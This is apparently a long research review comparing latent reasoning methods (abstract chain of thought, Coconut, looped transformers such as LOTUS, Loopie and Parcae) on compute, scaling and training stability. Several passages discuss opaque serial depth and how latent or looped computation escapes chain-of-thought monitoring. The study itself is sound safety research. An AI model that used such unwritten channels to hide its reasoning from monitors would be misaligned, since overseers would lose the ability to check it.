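In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) have the model reason in sampled tokens that are not words. Their method, abstract chain of thought, adds 64 new tokens to the model's vocabulary, and the model writes a sequence of up to 128 of them before its answer. The first stage of training lets the new tokens draw on a written solution but hides that solution from the answer, so the answer can use it only through the new tokens. The model then learns to produce the tokens from the question alone, and reinforcement learning refines the result.

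On MATH-500, Qwen3 8B scored 90.8% when reasoning in abstract tokens, using 144 tokens per question, including the answer. The same model trained to reason in words scored 92.6% with 1,671 tokens. The abstract-token version also trailed by about a point on AIME 2025 and on GPQA, but came out slightly ahead on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Shuffling the abstract tokens lowered the MATH-500 score by about eight points, so their order carries information.

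A choice among 64 tokens carries only six bits, so this channel is narrower than ordinary text. Whether it counts as a break in the unwritten computation depends on the definition. Redwood Research's measure, set out in full in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), treats abstract tokens as opaque because the model never learned them from human text. Redwood Research also considers a simpler rule that would count any sufficiently narrow channel as a break. Under that rule, abstract chain of thought would be as shallow as written reasoning, even though people can't read it.

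### From thousands of gates to millions

Suppose one forward pass of a model is 7,000 gates deep, slightly less than GPT-3's. If the model runs all its layers twice per token, its opaque serial depth is 14,000 gates, however much it writes. If it instead takes 1,000 latent steps, the depth is 7 million. A looped model would need 1,000 full loops per token to match that. With 128 abstract tokens, the depth would be about 900,000. Among open models with a written chain of thought, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000.

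A thousand tokens of ordinary written reasoning also involve 7 million gates in sequence, but the text divides them into pieces of 7,000. This is why two claims about the full-bandwidth transformer that seem to conflict can both be true. Wang and colleagues write that feedback does not increase the order of growth of the model's serial depth as it generates text, which is true of the total depth. Sheffield and colleagues single out the same design as a source of very high opaque depth, because the hidden state can carry computation forward without passing through the tokens the model still writes. Wang and colleagues accept that this makes the chain of thought harder to monitor.

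The count also assumes that nobody can read the hidden states. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make that assumption for Coconut but say it is unsettled whether the states are readable, since one can convert a latent step into its most likely tokens. When Hao and colleagues converted the first latent step for a word problem, the tokens often matched intermediate results of the calculation.

A trained model may also use far less depth than its design permits. Wang and colleagues took four finished MATH-500 answers, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to rebuild their model's cached keys and values by processing all the tokens of an answer at once. After three passes, the rebuilt values were within about 1.2% of the originals, and the most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Computing a 420-token answer token by token creates a path 24 × 420 = 10,080 layers long, while three passes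 take 3 × 24 = 72 layers. This model therefore seems to depend very little on long chains of unwritten computation, perhaps because most of its training used only one pass and none of its pretraining used more than three. The result is weak evidence about models that have learned to reason over hundreds of latent steps.

### Why Mamba and delta-rule layers add less depth

Many recent models replace some of their attention layers with layers that keep a running summary of the text and update it at every token. Mamba is one kind, and delta-rule layers, also called DeltaNets, are another. The software usually runs both one token after another, which looks like hidden-state feedback. The difference lies in the form of the update:

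Sₜ = AₜSₜ₋₁ + Bₜ

S is the running summary. A and B depend on what the layer receives at token *t*, but not on the earlier summary, so the layer can compute them for all known tokens at once. Two updates in a row then merge into one of the same form:

S₂ = A₂(A₁S₀ + B₁) + B₂ = (A₂A₁)S₀ + (A₂B₁ + B₂)

A program can merge neighboring tokens in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 tokens, instead of 1,024 steps, and about twenty for a million. Opaque serial depth is based on the shallowest reasonable circuit that computes the same function, so it reflects the pairwise method even if the software processes tokens one at a time.

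In Mamba, A only rescales the numbers in the summary, so each merge takes a few gates. A delta-rule layer first removes part of what the summary holds for a key, then writes a new value. Its A is a full matrix, so each merge requires a matrix multiplication, which includes sums. This adds more depth, but the depth still grows with powers of the logarithm of the text length. Hidden-state feedback has no such shortcut in general, because the state passes through attention and nonlinear functions on its way to the next token, and two of those steps can't be merged into one.

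Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses delta-rule layers and has a higher depth per layer than standard transformers. Redwood Research considers this somewhat concerning for monitoring, though probably less so than the same depth from ordinary stacked layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has a high gate count, but Redwood Research attributes this to a flaw in its own measure. About 12,200 of the model's gates come from a normalization routine that repeats many times on just 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it couldn't do hidden reasoning.

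## What a latent step costs compared with a written token

Supporters of latent reasoning expect it to use less compute than reasoning in written tokens, because a hidden state can hold far more information than a token and a model that does more of its work internally may write fewer tokens.

### How much a hidden state can hold

In Gemma 3 1B, a hidden state has room for about 1,000 times as many bits as a token. The ratio is higher in models with larger hidden states. With 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers and a vocabulary of 131,072 entries, it is 131,072 bits to 17, or about 7,700 to 1. (It is a coincidence that the same number appears twice.)

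A model doesn't necessarily use all this room. Two vectors that differ only in the last bit of one number count as different in this calculation, but the layers that read them will almost always respond in the same way. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a stricter condition for when a latent vector can hold more than a token:

d_eff × log₂ B > log₂ |V|

Here d_eff is the number of coordinates that effectively carry information, B is the number of distinguishable values each can take, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A vector needs only 18 coordinates with two distinguishable values each to carry more information than a 17-bit token. How much more it can usefully hold depends on how well one part of the system has learned to write such vectors and another part has learned to read them.

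*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) tested how much text input vectors can hold by optimizing them until a language model could reproduce a text from them. An input vector for Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers, in theory enough for 1,931 tokens. The researchers recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector. But they optimized these vectors for the text, whereas a model that reasons in hidden states has to produce useful ones while it reasons. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy, or information content, of the hidden states a model produces as it reads. In each layer, the entropy rose as the text got longer and then leveled off, which suggests that a layer can carry only a limited amount of information about the text.

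Written text also carries far less information per token than it theoretically could. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) studied the notes that AI agents keep during long tasks. By its calculation, the notes for its benchmark need at least 110 to 281 bits, which would fit in 7 to 17 tokens. In practice, the most compact wording that a model could read back reliably took about 20 tokens per item. The ratio of 7,700 therefore compares two theoretical limits and doesn't show how many written tokens a latent step can replace.

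The 17-bit limit applies to each token, but a chain of thought accumulates tokens. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the chain as the evolving state of the computation. A thousand tokens can hold up to 17,000 bits, and the model can attend to any of them later. By contrast, each pass of a loop replaces the hidden state it started from.

### When shorter answers pay for a loop

Each written token takes a full forward pass and a permanent place in the context, which the model has to process when it generates later tokens. A latent step in Coconut takes about the same computation, so it saves work only if the model needs fewer steps. A loop repeats only some of the layers and doesn't lengthen the text. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) calculate that running *m* of a model's *N* layers a second time multiplies the computation per token by (N + m)/N. For the loops they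 tested, this gives 1.25 to 1.29, and they measured a slowdown of 1.2 to 1.3 times on an Nvidia H100 chip.

GLM-5.4, a looped model that the Chinese company Z.ai announced in November 2026, shows how much shorter the output has to get. According to Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, the first 26 layers run once, the next 28 run twice and the last 24 run once. The model has 78 layers but applies 106 per token, which is 36% more. Suppose it would write T tokens without the loop, and the loop shortens its output by a fraction s. The two versions cost the same when

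106 × (1 − s) × T = 78 × T, so s = 1 − 78/106 ≈ 26%

Z.ai compared looped and unlooped versions of a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model. The looped version wrote between 2% and about 15% fewer tokens. If it repeats the same share of its layers as GLM-5.4, it still uses 16% to 33% more layer applications per answer. Any net gain therefore has to come from better answers or from using fewer parameters. The looped version did score higher on all five tests.

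This estimate leaves out attention compute and memory use, both of which fall when outputs are shorter. It also leaves out the prompt, whose tokens go through the loop too. If the prompt is as long as the original output, the output has to shrink by 53% to keep total compute the same.

The outputs may have become shorter because of extra training rather than the loop. The looped version received about 10% more training compute, and Maier points out that the results can't separate the two effects. Training alone can change output length a great deal. Caveman's *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (2026) describes further training of Inkling 2 Mini, a looped model from the AI company Thinking Machines, to remove repeated checks and dead ends from its reasoning. With the loop unchanged, this training cut reasoning tokens by 43% across nine benchmarks at the highest effort setting, with no loss of accuracy.

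Inkling 2 Mini runs 12 of its 24 layers three times, for 48 layer applications per token. Judging by layer count, it would have to write half as many tokens to use no more compute than it would without the loop. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives 3.4 billion active parameters, or 5.4 billion counting the repeats, and by that measure output would have to shrink by 37%. Thinking Machines also reports that in a research version with an adjustable loop count, the chain of thought got shorter with more loops.

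Comparisons with other companies' models are less informative about the loop. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), Inkling 2 Mini writes about 38% more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B for the same overall score, but uses about 2.8 times less compute. Much of that difference comes from its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token, while the Qwen model uses all 27 billion.

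Sukthanker and Cameron tested more directly whether the compute for a loop would do more good as longer written answers. They added loops to three Qwen3.5 models during fine-tuning and trained copies on the same data without the loop. They then compared each looped model with the best result its copy achieved at any output limit that cost no more. These are average scores on GSM8K and MATH-500, in percent:

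| Model size | Best unlooped result at no greater cost | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 54.8 | 57.3 |
| 4 billion | 88.2 | 87.7 |
| 9 billion | 90.2 | 90.2 |

Only the smallest model gained from looping. In all these runs, a rule stopped the reasoning 512 tokens before the limit so that the model always had room to answer. At 0.8 billion parameters, this rule alone raised the unlooped model's score from 44% to 54%, while the loop alone raised it to only 48%. Sukthanker and Cameron added their loops with at most half a billion tokens of fine-tuning, so their results don't rule out larger gains from loops that a model learns during pretraining.

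They conclude that a loop requiring little computation to add is useful only when the model can't have more parameters, for example because it has to fit on a phone. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a version of Qwen3-1.7B looped twice uses 22% less computation per token than Qwen3-4B and has about half as many parameters. But as Sukthanker and Cameron note, it is still less accurate.

Looping may also work better as an addition to written reasoning than as a replacement for it. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports only single-digit gains from looping alone in an instruction-tuned coding model, and concludes that the two methods complement each other.

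### Advantages of written tokens

Reducing a hidden state to one token throws away almost everything in it, but this also removes errors. If a hidden state is slightly off but the model still samples the same token, layer 1 receives the same embedding at the next step as it would have without the error. With hidden-state feedback, the error enters the next step and can grow. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) describes such drift in a small recursive model that solves Sudoku puzzles. The model performed well when it received its starting state again at every step, and much worse when it didn't.

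The disadvantage of a written token is that it commits the model to one next step, whereas a latent thought can in principle represent several possible steps at once (*The Weight of Silence*, 2026). But that paper, which studies a chess model, also questions the common view that models use latent thoughts as a scratchpad. Coconut's results on ProsQA raise the same doubt.

Text can also be used outside the model. People and programs can check a written calculation line by line, and search engines and code interpreters take text as input. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* proposes compressing what a tool returns into latent vectors, which the agent reads without any change to its weights. The agent still has to send its commands in a form the tool accepts.

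Sampling matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model typically attempts the same problem many times and training makes the choices behind the better attempts more likely. Sampled tokens make the attempts differ, and the model assigns each token a probability that training can adjust. Latent steps without randomness come out the same every time, so attempts at the same problem can differ only once the model starts to write. Random starting noise, as in Huginn, may not help much, because that model learns to reach similar states from different starting points. Abstract chain of thought keeps the advantage of sampling, and a looped model that still writes out its reasoning keeps all the advantages of text.

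Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, prove that each method has an advantage on certain problems. They treat a problem as a network of small calculations, some of which depend on others. Written reasoning can work through these one at a time, so the number of steps grows with the number of calculations. A sufficiently large latent model can use each step to do every calculation whose inputs are ready, so its number of steps grows only with the longest chain of dependent calculations. In an experiment on whether one point in a network of 32 could be reached from another, a looped model scored 99% with six loops, while written reasoning scored 88% with 32 steps and 100% with 64. However, a loop takes more computation than a written step because it reprocesses the whole sequence. Written reasoning has the advantage in approximate counting,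 such as estimating how many solutions a puzzle has, because sampling its steps allows it to run randomized algorithms. This proof assumes that randomness makes some counting problems easier to approximate, and it applies only to latent models that sample nothing until they produce output.

### Why latent reasoning fell behind in larger models

Latent methods match written reasoning in very small models but have fallen behind as models grew. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, measured this on GSM8K and developed a looped method, LOTUS, that nearly closes the gap. SIM-CoT is an earlier method that produces latent steps one after another, as Coconut does. The scores are in percent:

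| Model | No reasoning | Written reasoning | SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 19.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 58.4 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3 | 71.5 | 62.3 | 70.0 |

Fan and colleagues see two problems with the earlier methods. Many of them, like Coconut, are slow because they compute latent steps in sequence. They also lack a direct target for each step, whereas a model trained on written solutions gets the correct token at every position. Without such targets, latent steps can drift away from meaningful computation and make training unstable in larger models.

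LOTUS adds 150 latent positions after the question, in six blocks of 25. Each block corresponds to one step of a written solution. LOTUS processes all 150 positions together in six loops, each time adding the previous hidden states to the starting vectors. During training, the final hidden state at each position has to predict the matching token of the written solution. When LOTUS answers a question, it skips this prediction and writes the answer from the hidden states.

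The 3B model's score depends on both the loops and the targets. It fell from 70.0% to 63.3% without the targets, and a version trained with only two loops scored 14.6%. The score was 49.7% with one position per solution step instead of 25. A single hidden state can hold a whole step, but this training method has it predict only one token.

On the 3B model, LOTUS finished its reasoning in 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for written reasoning. When the written solutions used full sentences instead of short formulas, LOTUS took 141 milliseconds and written reasoning took 964, with almost the same accuracy (68.1% and 68.4%).

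LOTUS saves time but not computation. It runs 150 positions through six loops, which means processing 900 positions, while the short written solutions in the Coconut experiments averaged about 25 tokens. LOTUS is faster because the chip handles the positions in parallel. Increasing their number from 6 to 300 added only 30 milliseconds. But Fan and colleagues measured one question at a time, and a busy server would have less spare capacity for the extra work.

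LOTUS still depends on written reasoning, since it learned from 385,000 worked solutions. Its latent states stay fairly close to that text. When Fan and colleagues converted the final states to their most likely tokens, 70.9% matched the reference solution. Because 99% of GSM8K problems need at most six steps, these results don't show whether the method would work for reasoning that now takes thousands of tokens.

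## What an extra loop is worth at equal training compute

Each extra loop also adds computation for every token of training text. A developer could instead use that computation for more layers with their own weights, or for training on more text. Researchers disagree about which use is best, largely because they compare looped models against different baselines.

### What each comparison holds fixed

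An equal-parameter comparison tests a looped model against a model with the same number of weights that runs every layer once. The looped model usually performs better, as Huginn did in its developers' test, but it also does more computation.

In an equal-depth comparison, the looped model and the standard model run the same number of layers per token. The looped model repeats some of its layers, so it has fewer parameters but uses about the same compute per token.

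In an equal-compute comparison, researchers train each design with the same total number of arithmetic operations. That total is roughly the number of operations per token times the number of tokens, so for each design they can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more.

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) calculate how the first two choices affect a transformer with a hidden size of 2,176. The looped versions run their middle layers eight times, and the last two columns assume a text of about 4,000 tokens.

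| Model | Layers run per token | Parameters (millions) | Operations per token (billions) | KV cache (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlooped | 20 | 1,136 | 3.1 | 0.71 |
| Looped, equal depth | 20 | 350 | 3.3 | 0.71 |
| Looped, equal parameters | 132 | 1,146 | 20.0 | 4.71 |

A chip with 80 GB of memory could process 105 such texts at once with the unlooped model, but only 16 with the looped model of equal size.

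Models trained with equal compute can still differ in how much compute they need to run. *UpLoop* (2026) describes a training schedule that starts with a quarter of the layers, adds more in stages and turns on the loop only in the last stage. The early stages save enough compute to offset the loop, so the looped model matches an unlooped one in parameters, training tokens and training compute. But it still runs more layers for each token it generates.

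### The value of one recurrence

Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 models on educational web text, all with a depth of 20 layers per token. Two opening and two closing layers run once. The other 16 layer applications come from 16 separate layers, eight layers run twice, four run four times, or two run eight times. The unlooped models have between 35 million and 1.1 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and the training budgets range from 4.6 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ operations. One formula describes all the results:

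L = E + A(N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

L is the loss, the average error in predicting unseen text, and D is the number of training tokens. N_once is the number of parameters outside the loop, N_rec is the number inside it, and r is the loop count. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

The exponent φ measures how much repeating a block helps. A value of 1 would mean that running a block twice is as good as having two separate blocks, and 0 that the second run adds nothing. The best fit is 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53.

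At equal training compute, the unlooped models therefore had the lowest loss. The best two-loop models had a loss 0.03 to 0.06 higher, and the best eight-loop models 0.09 to 0.12 higher. In a further pair of runs with about 20 times the compute of the largest earlier runs, a four-loop model's loss was still 0.061 higher than the unlooped model's.

The post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a speculation that running a block twice multiplies a model's effective parameters by about 1.38, so that a model with 10 trillion parameters would perform like one with 13.8 trillion. The number agrees with the fitted law, since 2^0.46 ≈ 1.38, against 2 for separate layers. But in the law it applies only to the repeated block. The two-loop models store 12 layers and repeat eight of them:

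4 + 8 × 1.38 ≈ 15

Such a model performs like one with 15 layers' worth of parameters, 1.25 times as many as it stores, but each training token takes as much computation as in a 20-layer model. With the same layout, the model with 10 trillion parameters would perform like one with 12.5 trillion and take as much computation per token as one with almost 17 trillion. It would perform like a 13.8-trillion-parameter model only if the loop covered every layer, which would double the unlooped model's computation. Both performance estimates are extrapolated from a law fitted to models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

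The exponent also depends on how the model is built and trained. Many developers save compute by sending the training signal back through only the last few loops, as Huginn's did. When Schwethelm and colleagues sent it back through only the later half, the loss fell because they could use the saved compute to train on more text, but φ dropped to 0.38. Hyperconnections, which here carry two parallel versions of the hidden state between loops, raised φ to 0.65, and the two-loop model then matched or beat the unlooped one at some budgets. The unlooped model didn't get hyperconnections, though it could also use them.

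The formula implies that more loops always add capacity. Schwethelm and colleagues regard this as an approximation for small loop counts. To test larger counts, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) at Meta fitted several formulas to models with up to eight loops and used them to predict the loss at 16 loops, in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*. A formula in which the benefit levels off had a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.031 for one with a fixed exponent like φ.

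### Larger budgets and repeated data

A disadvantage at small budgets would matter less if looped models improved faster as compute grew. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested this with budgets of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, tuning each design separately. They measured how many times as much compute a standard transformer needs to match each design's loss. If this multiplier rises with the budget, that design has a better scaling exponent.

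Most of the advantage of Chen, Vegesna and colleagues' two-loop model came from its "boundary operator", which doesn't require a loop. It rescales the hidden state and adds back the output of the opening layers. In a model that ran each layer once, the operator gave a multiplier of 1.12 at the smallest budget and 1.25 at the largest. Running the middle layers twice with shared weights gave about 1.26 at the largest budget, judging by the reported ratios. With separate weights for the second pass, the multiplier was 1.34. Sharing weights therefore didn't improve the exponent, and it required a roughly constant 6% to 8% more compute. With fresh data, the best loop count was between one and two at every budget.

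Increasing the depth partway through training helped more. Some models switched from two passes through the middle layers to four, and their multipliers reached 1.36 with shared weights and 1.55 with separate ones. Both designs had a better exponent than the standard transformer. Looping can therefore make a model deeper during training without adding parameters, but copying the layers and training the copies separately works better if there is enough memory.

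Looping was more useful when data were scarce. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues also trained models for ten epochs on the same 100 million tokens. As the compute budget grew, the best loop count rose from about one to about seven. Looped models matched the best loss of larger models without loops while using 2.2 times less compute.

Their explanation is that overfitting, or learning quirks of the training text that don't carry over to new text, depends on how many parameters a model stores rather than how many layers it runs. Two results support this. The best strength of weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting, rose with model size but hardly changed with the loop count, and versions with separate weights for each pass through the layers failed to beat the single-pass model. This could matter for large developers, whose compute is growing faster than the supply of good text, but 100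 million tokens is a tiny corpus and ten passes over it is a lot of repetition.

### Reasoning and memorization

Average loss can hide differences between tasks. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) compared looped models with unlooped ones of equal size and of equal compute. According to *Tying the Loop* (2026), they found that *k* layers run *L* times nearly match *kL* separate layers on reasoning tasks. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues report that the looped models did much worse on memorization at equal depth. The looped models also had worse perplexity at equal compute, so they reasoned better than their perplexity would suggest.

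Saunshi and colleagues suggest that many reasoning problems need depth but not necessarily more parameters. This fits an experiment in which Ouro's developers found that looping didn't help models store more facts.

Schwethelm and colleagues could not confirm that looped models have an advantage in reasoning. On arithmetic word problems and simple reasoning tasks, their looped and unlooped models differed no more than repeated training runs did. Factual knowledge got worse with more loops, although the exponent fitted to the factual questions, 0.58, was somewhat higher than the one for general text.

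The Meta study offers a larger test. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi trained a looped and an unlooped model with about 1.5 × 10²² operations each. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of the small networks, or experts, in each layer. The looped model could run with different loop counts after training. These are the scores in percent with four loops:

| Test | Unlooped, 2.9B parameters | Looped, 1.3B parameters |
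|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 46.9 | 42.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 39.8 | 27.1 |
| Average of 14 tests | 50.2 | 46.7 |

The looped model reasons about as well as the other model with less than half the parameters, but it stores far fewer facts and needs 1.5 times as much computation per token. It was also trained on about 3 trillion tokens, compared with 6 trillion for the other model, so its smaller size may not be the only reason it stores fewer facts.

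### Where Loopie's gain comes from

*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Loopie as an answer to the long-standing finding that extra parameters beat extra loops at equal training compute. The larger Loopie model has 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion of them for each token. It runs each layer twice in a row before moving to the next, whereas Ouro runs the whole stack and then repeats it.

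Loopie was compared with an unlooped model built like Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. Both trained on 800 billion tokens. Loopie was behind at first but overtook the larger model on the average of eight benchmarks after about 600 billion tokens. Looped models also beat unlooped ones in four smaller comparisons, where the unlooped models had between 150 million and 1 billion parameters.

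The two models took the same time to train on the same hardware, but they didn't do the same number of operations. Loopie runs 27 layers twice, with a hidden size of 2,304. The unlooped model runs 48 layers once, with a hidden size of 2,048. The main part of the computation grows with the number of layer applications and the square of the hidden size:

(54 × 2,304²) / (48 × 2,048²) ≈ 1.42

Loopie thus does about 42% more computation in the same time. Gao and colleagues attribute this entirely to savings in activation memory, which holds intermediate results that training needs later. To save space, the software stores the hidden state only at certain points and recomputes the rest. In Loopie, both passes through a layer count as one unit, so the software stores about 37% less than it does for the unlooped model. The freed memory lets each chip process twice as many texts at once, which keeps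 it busier. Gao and colleagues then used the time saved to train a wider and deeper model.

A reader commenting on the post about Astra puts the speedup at about 30% and attributes it to better use of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. Gao and colleagues attribute it to memory capacity instead. Bandwidth may also play a part, because larger batches can reduce how often a chip loads the same weights, but Gao and colleagues don't separate out this effect.

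The gain may not depend on sharing weights. An ordinary model could in principle treat two different layers as one unit and keep fewer hidden states in the same way, though it would still need more memory for its weights. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, because they used the same storage policy for both models. Loopie shows that a looped model can make better use of the same chips for the same time, but not that adding loops works better than adding parameters for the same number of operations.

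### Matching parameters, compute and cache

Mixture-of-experts models allow a stricter comparison, because a developer can add experts without adding much computation per token. *SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, uses this to match looped and unlooped models on parameters, compute per token and KV cache. In one example, the unlooped model has 12 layers, a hidden size of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped model runs its middle six layers twice, for 18 layer applications. It has a smaller hidden size of 1,056 to offset the extra computation, and 288 experts per layer to restore the parameter count.

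The looped models had a lower loss at every size, up to 54 billion parameters. They saved 7% to 10% of training compute at 10²⁰ operations and 15% to 18% at 10²¹, according to the fitted scaling laws. At 10²², beyond the range of the experiments, the estimated saving is 20% to 24%, but the 95% interval starts at zero for two of the three model families.

These looped models are also deeper and narrower than their baselines. Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopTitan*, built a control to find out whether this shape explains the gain. It has 18 layer applications too, but every layer has its own weights. To keep the total number of parameters the same, each middle layer has half as many experts. They trained the models with two optimizers, the rules that turn errors into changes to the weights. The table shows how far each design lowered the loss below that of the 12-layer model, in thousandths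 of a bit per byte:

| Design | AdamW optimizer | Muon optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers run twice | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Same depth, separate layers | 7.0 | 3.8 |

The separate layers did at least as well, and the differences between the two designs were within the noise. Switching the 12-layer model from AdamW to Muon improved it by 23.6.

Tian and colleagues also ran the middle layers of the 12-layer model twice without shrinking anything, which took 31% more compute and lowered the loss by 11.5. A model with 18 separate layers and the same compute lowered it by 10.4, slightly less than the loop did. But they estimate that using the extra compute to train on more text would have lowered it by 13.4.

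In *SMELT*, an unlooped model with 18 layers did worse than one with 12, which suggests that shared layers are easier to train at that depth. Tian and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies used different data, and *SMELT*'s models trained for much longer relative to their size. All of Tian and colleagues' comparisons with separate layers also used less than 10²⁰ operations, the smallest budget for which *SMELT* reports a saving. Sharing weights could therefore still have a benefit that appears only in larger runs.

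### How many loops

When training compute is the main limit, the evidence favors two loops at most. *SMELT* matched the three budgets and reported a loss of 1.945 with one pass, 1.926 with two, 1.939 with three and 1.936 with four. Each extra loop forces the model to be narrower, and beyond two loops the narrowing hurts more than the extra looping helps. Gao and colleagues also found that the benefit of an additional loop was largest at two. The results of Schwethelm and colleagues and of Tian and colleagues give little reason to loop at all if a developer can use separate layers instead.

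Higher loop counts make sense when the number of parameters or the memory for weights is limited. Parcae's developers found that, with the number of parameters fixed, the best loop count rises with training compute. Under Meta's fitted law, the best count also rises with larger budgets and with more experts. With training compute fixed at 5 × 10²¹ operations, the law predicts that two loops are best if the weights have to fit in 3 GB, but that no looping is best if 10 GB is available. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) describes how to run mixture-of-experts models through more than two loops. In one of its comparisons, all models have 700 million parameters and train on 10 billion tokens, so those with more loops also use more compute.

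No public test settles what an extra loop is worth in frontier models. Meta ran its comparison at 1.5 × 10²² operations, several hundred times fewer than the 10²⁵ that Chen, Vegesna and colleagues give for a modern pretraining run. According to Tian and colleagues, the developers of GLM-5.4 report that looped models trained from scratch still do worse than unlooped ones at equal pretraining compute. The developers added the loop to a partly trained model.

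## Keeping repeated layers stable in training

Comparisons at equal compute assume that the looped model trains properly, but many looped models don't. Ouro's training became unstable at eight loops. *Closing the Loop* reports that Huginn's first large run stalled because the hidden states became the same for every token.

A one-line example shows why repetition causes trouble. Suppose the hidden state is a single number h, and each loop multiplies it by a and adds an input:

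h ← a·h + input

Suppose each loop multiplies the state h by a and adds an input of 1, with h starting at 0. With a = 1.1, h reaches 201 after 32 loops and keeps growing faster. With a = 0.9, it reaches 9.7 after 32 loops and levels off at 10. If the starting value is off by 1, the result after 32 loops is off by 21 when a = 1.1 and by 0.03 when a = 0.9. In a stack of 32 different layers, some factors can be above 1 and others below, but a loop applies the same factor every time.

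The training signal passes backwards through the same loops, and each loop multiplies it by a again. By the time it reaches the first loop, it has exploded if a = 1.1, and only 3% of it remains if a = 0.9.

A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a matrix A replaces the number a. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches vectors in particular directions, and its spectral radius is the largest of their absolute values. Repeated multiplication by A makes the state grow without limit if the spectral radius is above 1 and shrink toward zero if it is below 1.

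### Four remedies and what they cost

The first remedy is to feed the input in again on every loop, as Huginn does. Otherwise, a state that is multiplied by 0.9 on each loop would fade toward zero and lose the information about the question. Feeding the input in again takes little computation, but it keeps pulling the state back toward the input, which can hurt mathematical reasoning.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) compared eight open models from four families. Those that reread the input improved or leveled off with more loops, and adding noise to their hidden states did not affect them. Models that only carry the state forward predicted text best within the number of loops used in training, and their reasoning-tuned versions got worse with each extra loop. The families also differ in other ways, so rereading may not explain the whole difference.

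Normalization, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size, is the usual way to stop it from growing. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, found that its position matters much more than its type. They trained small one-layer looped transformers to add four-digit numbers, using four loops. Some versions normalized only within the layer's own computation, as in x + f(Norm(x)), so every loop added to the full-size old state. These models stayed accurate for a while beyond four loops, then failed as the state grew. Others normalized after the addition, as in Norm(x + f(x)). This kept the state bounded, but accuracy fell sooner because the state settled at values that gave wrong answers.

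Drawing the loop count at random during training keeps the model from depending on one count. In the addition experiments, models of the first type then stayed accurate far beyond their training range, although their states still drifted. Models of the second type became hard to train, and with a wide range of loop counts some never learned to add. Random counts also make training take a lot of compute if the average is high, as with Huginn's 32.

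Backpropagating through only the last few loops reduces the compute and memory needed for training. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, count two operations per parameter and token for a loop that only runs forward, and six for a loop that is also backpropagated through. For 32 loops, full backpropagation takes 32 × 6 = 192 operations per parameter and token. Backpropagating through only the last eight takes 8 × 6 + 24 × 2 = 96, half as many, and requires storing intermediate results for only a quarter of the loops. The opening layers still learn, because their output enters every loop. But training no longer corrects the early loops for their effect on the answer, which is consistent with the lower value per recurrence that Schwethelm and colleagues measured when they cut backpropagation short.

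### Parcae's limit on the carried-over state

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, apply the linear example to a whole language model. They write each loop as

hₜ₊₁ = A·hₜ + B·e + R(hₜ, e)

Here e is the output of the opening layers, A determines how much of the old state carries over, B brings in the input, and R is what attention and the MLPs add. Without R, the update reduces to the one-line example, and the state stays bounded if the spectral radius of A is below 1.

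Earlier designs don't ensure this. If a model adds the input to the state, the spectral radius is exactly 1. Huginn combines them with a learned matrix that can take any values. When Prairie and colleagues trained models of this kind at several learning rates, the runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of at least 1, while those that converged had stayed below 1.

Parcae makes A diagonal, so each number in the hidden state has its own factor:

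aᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ × exp(αᵢ))

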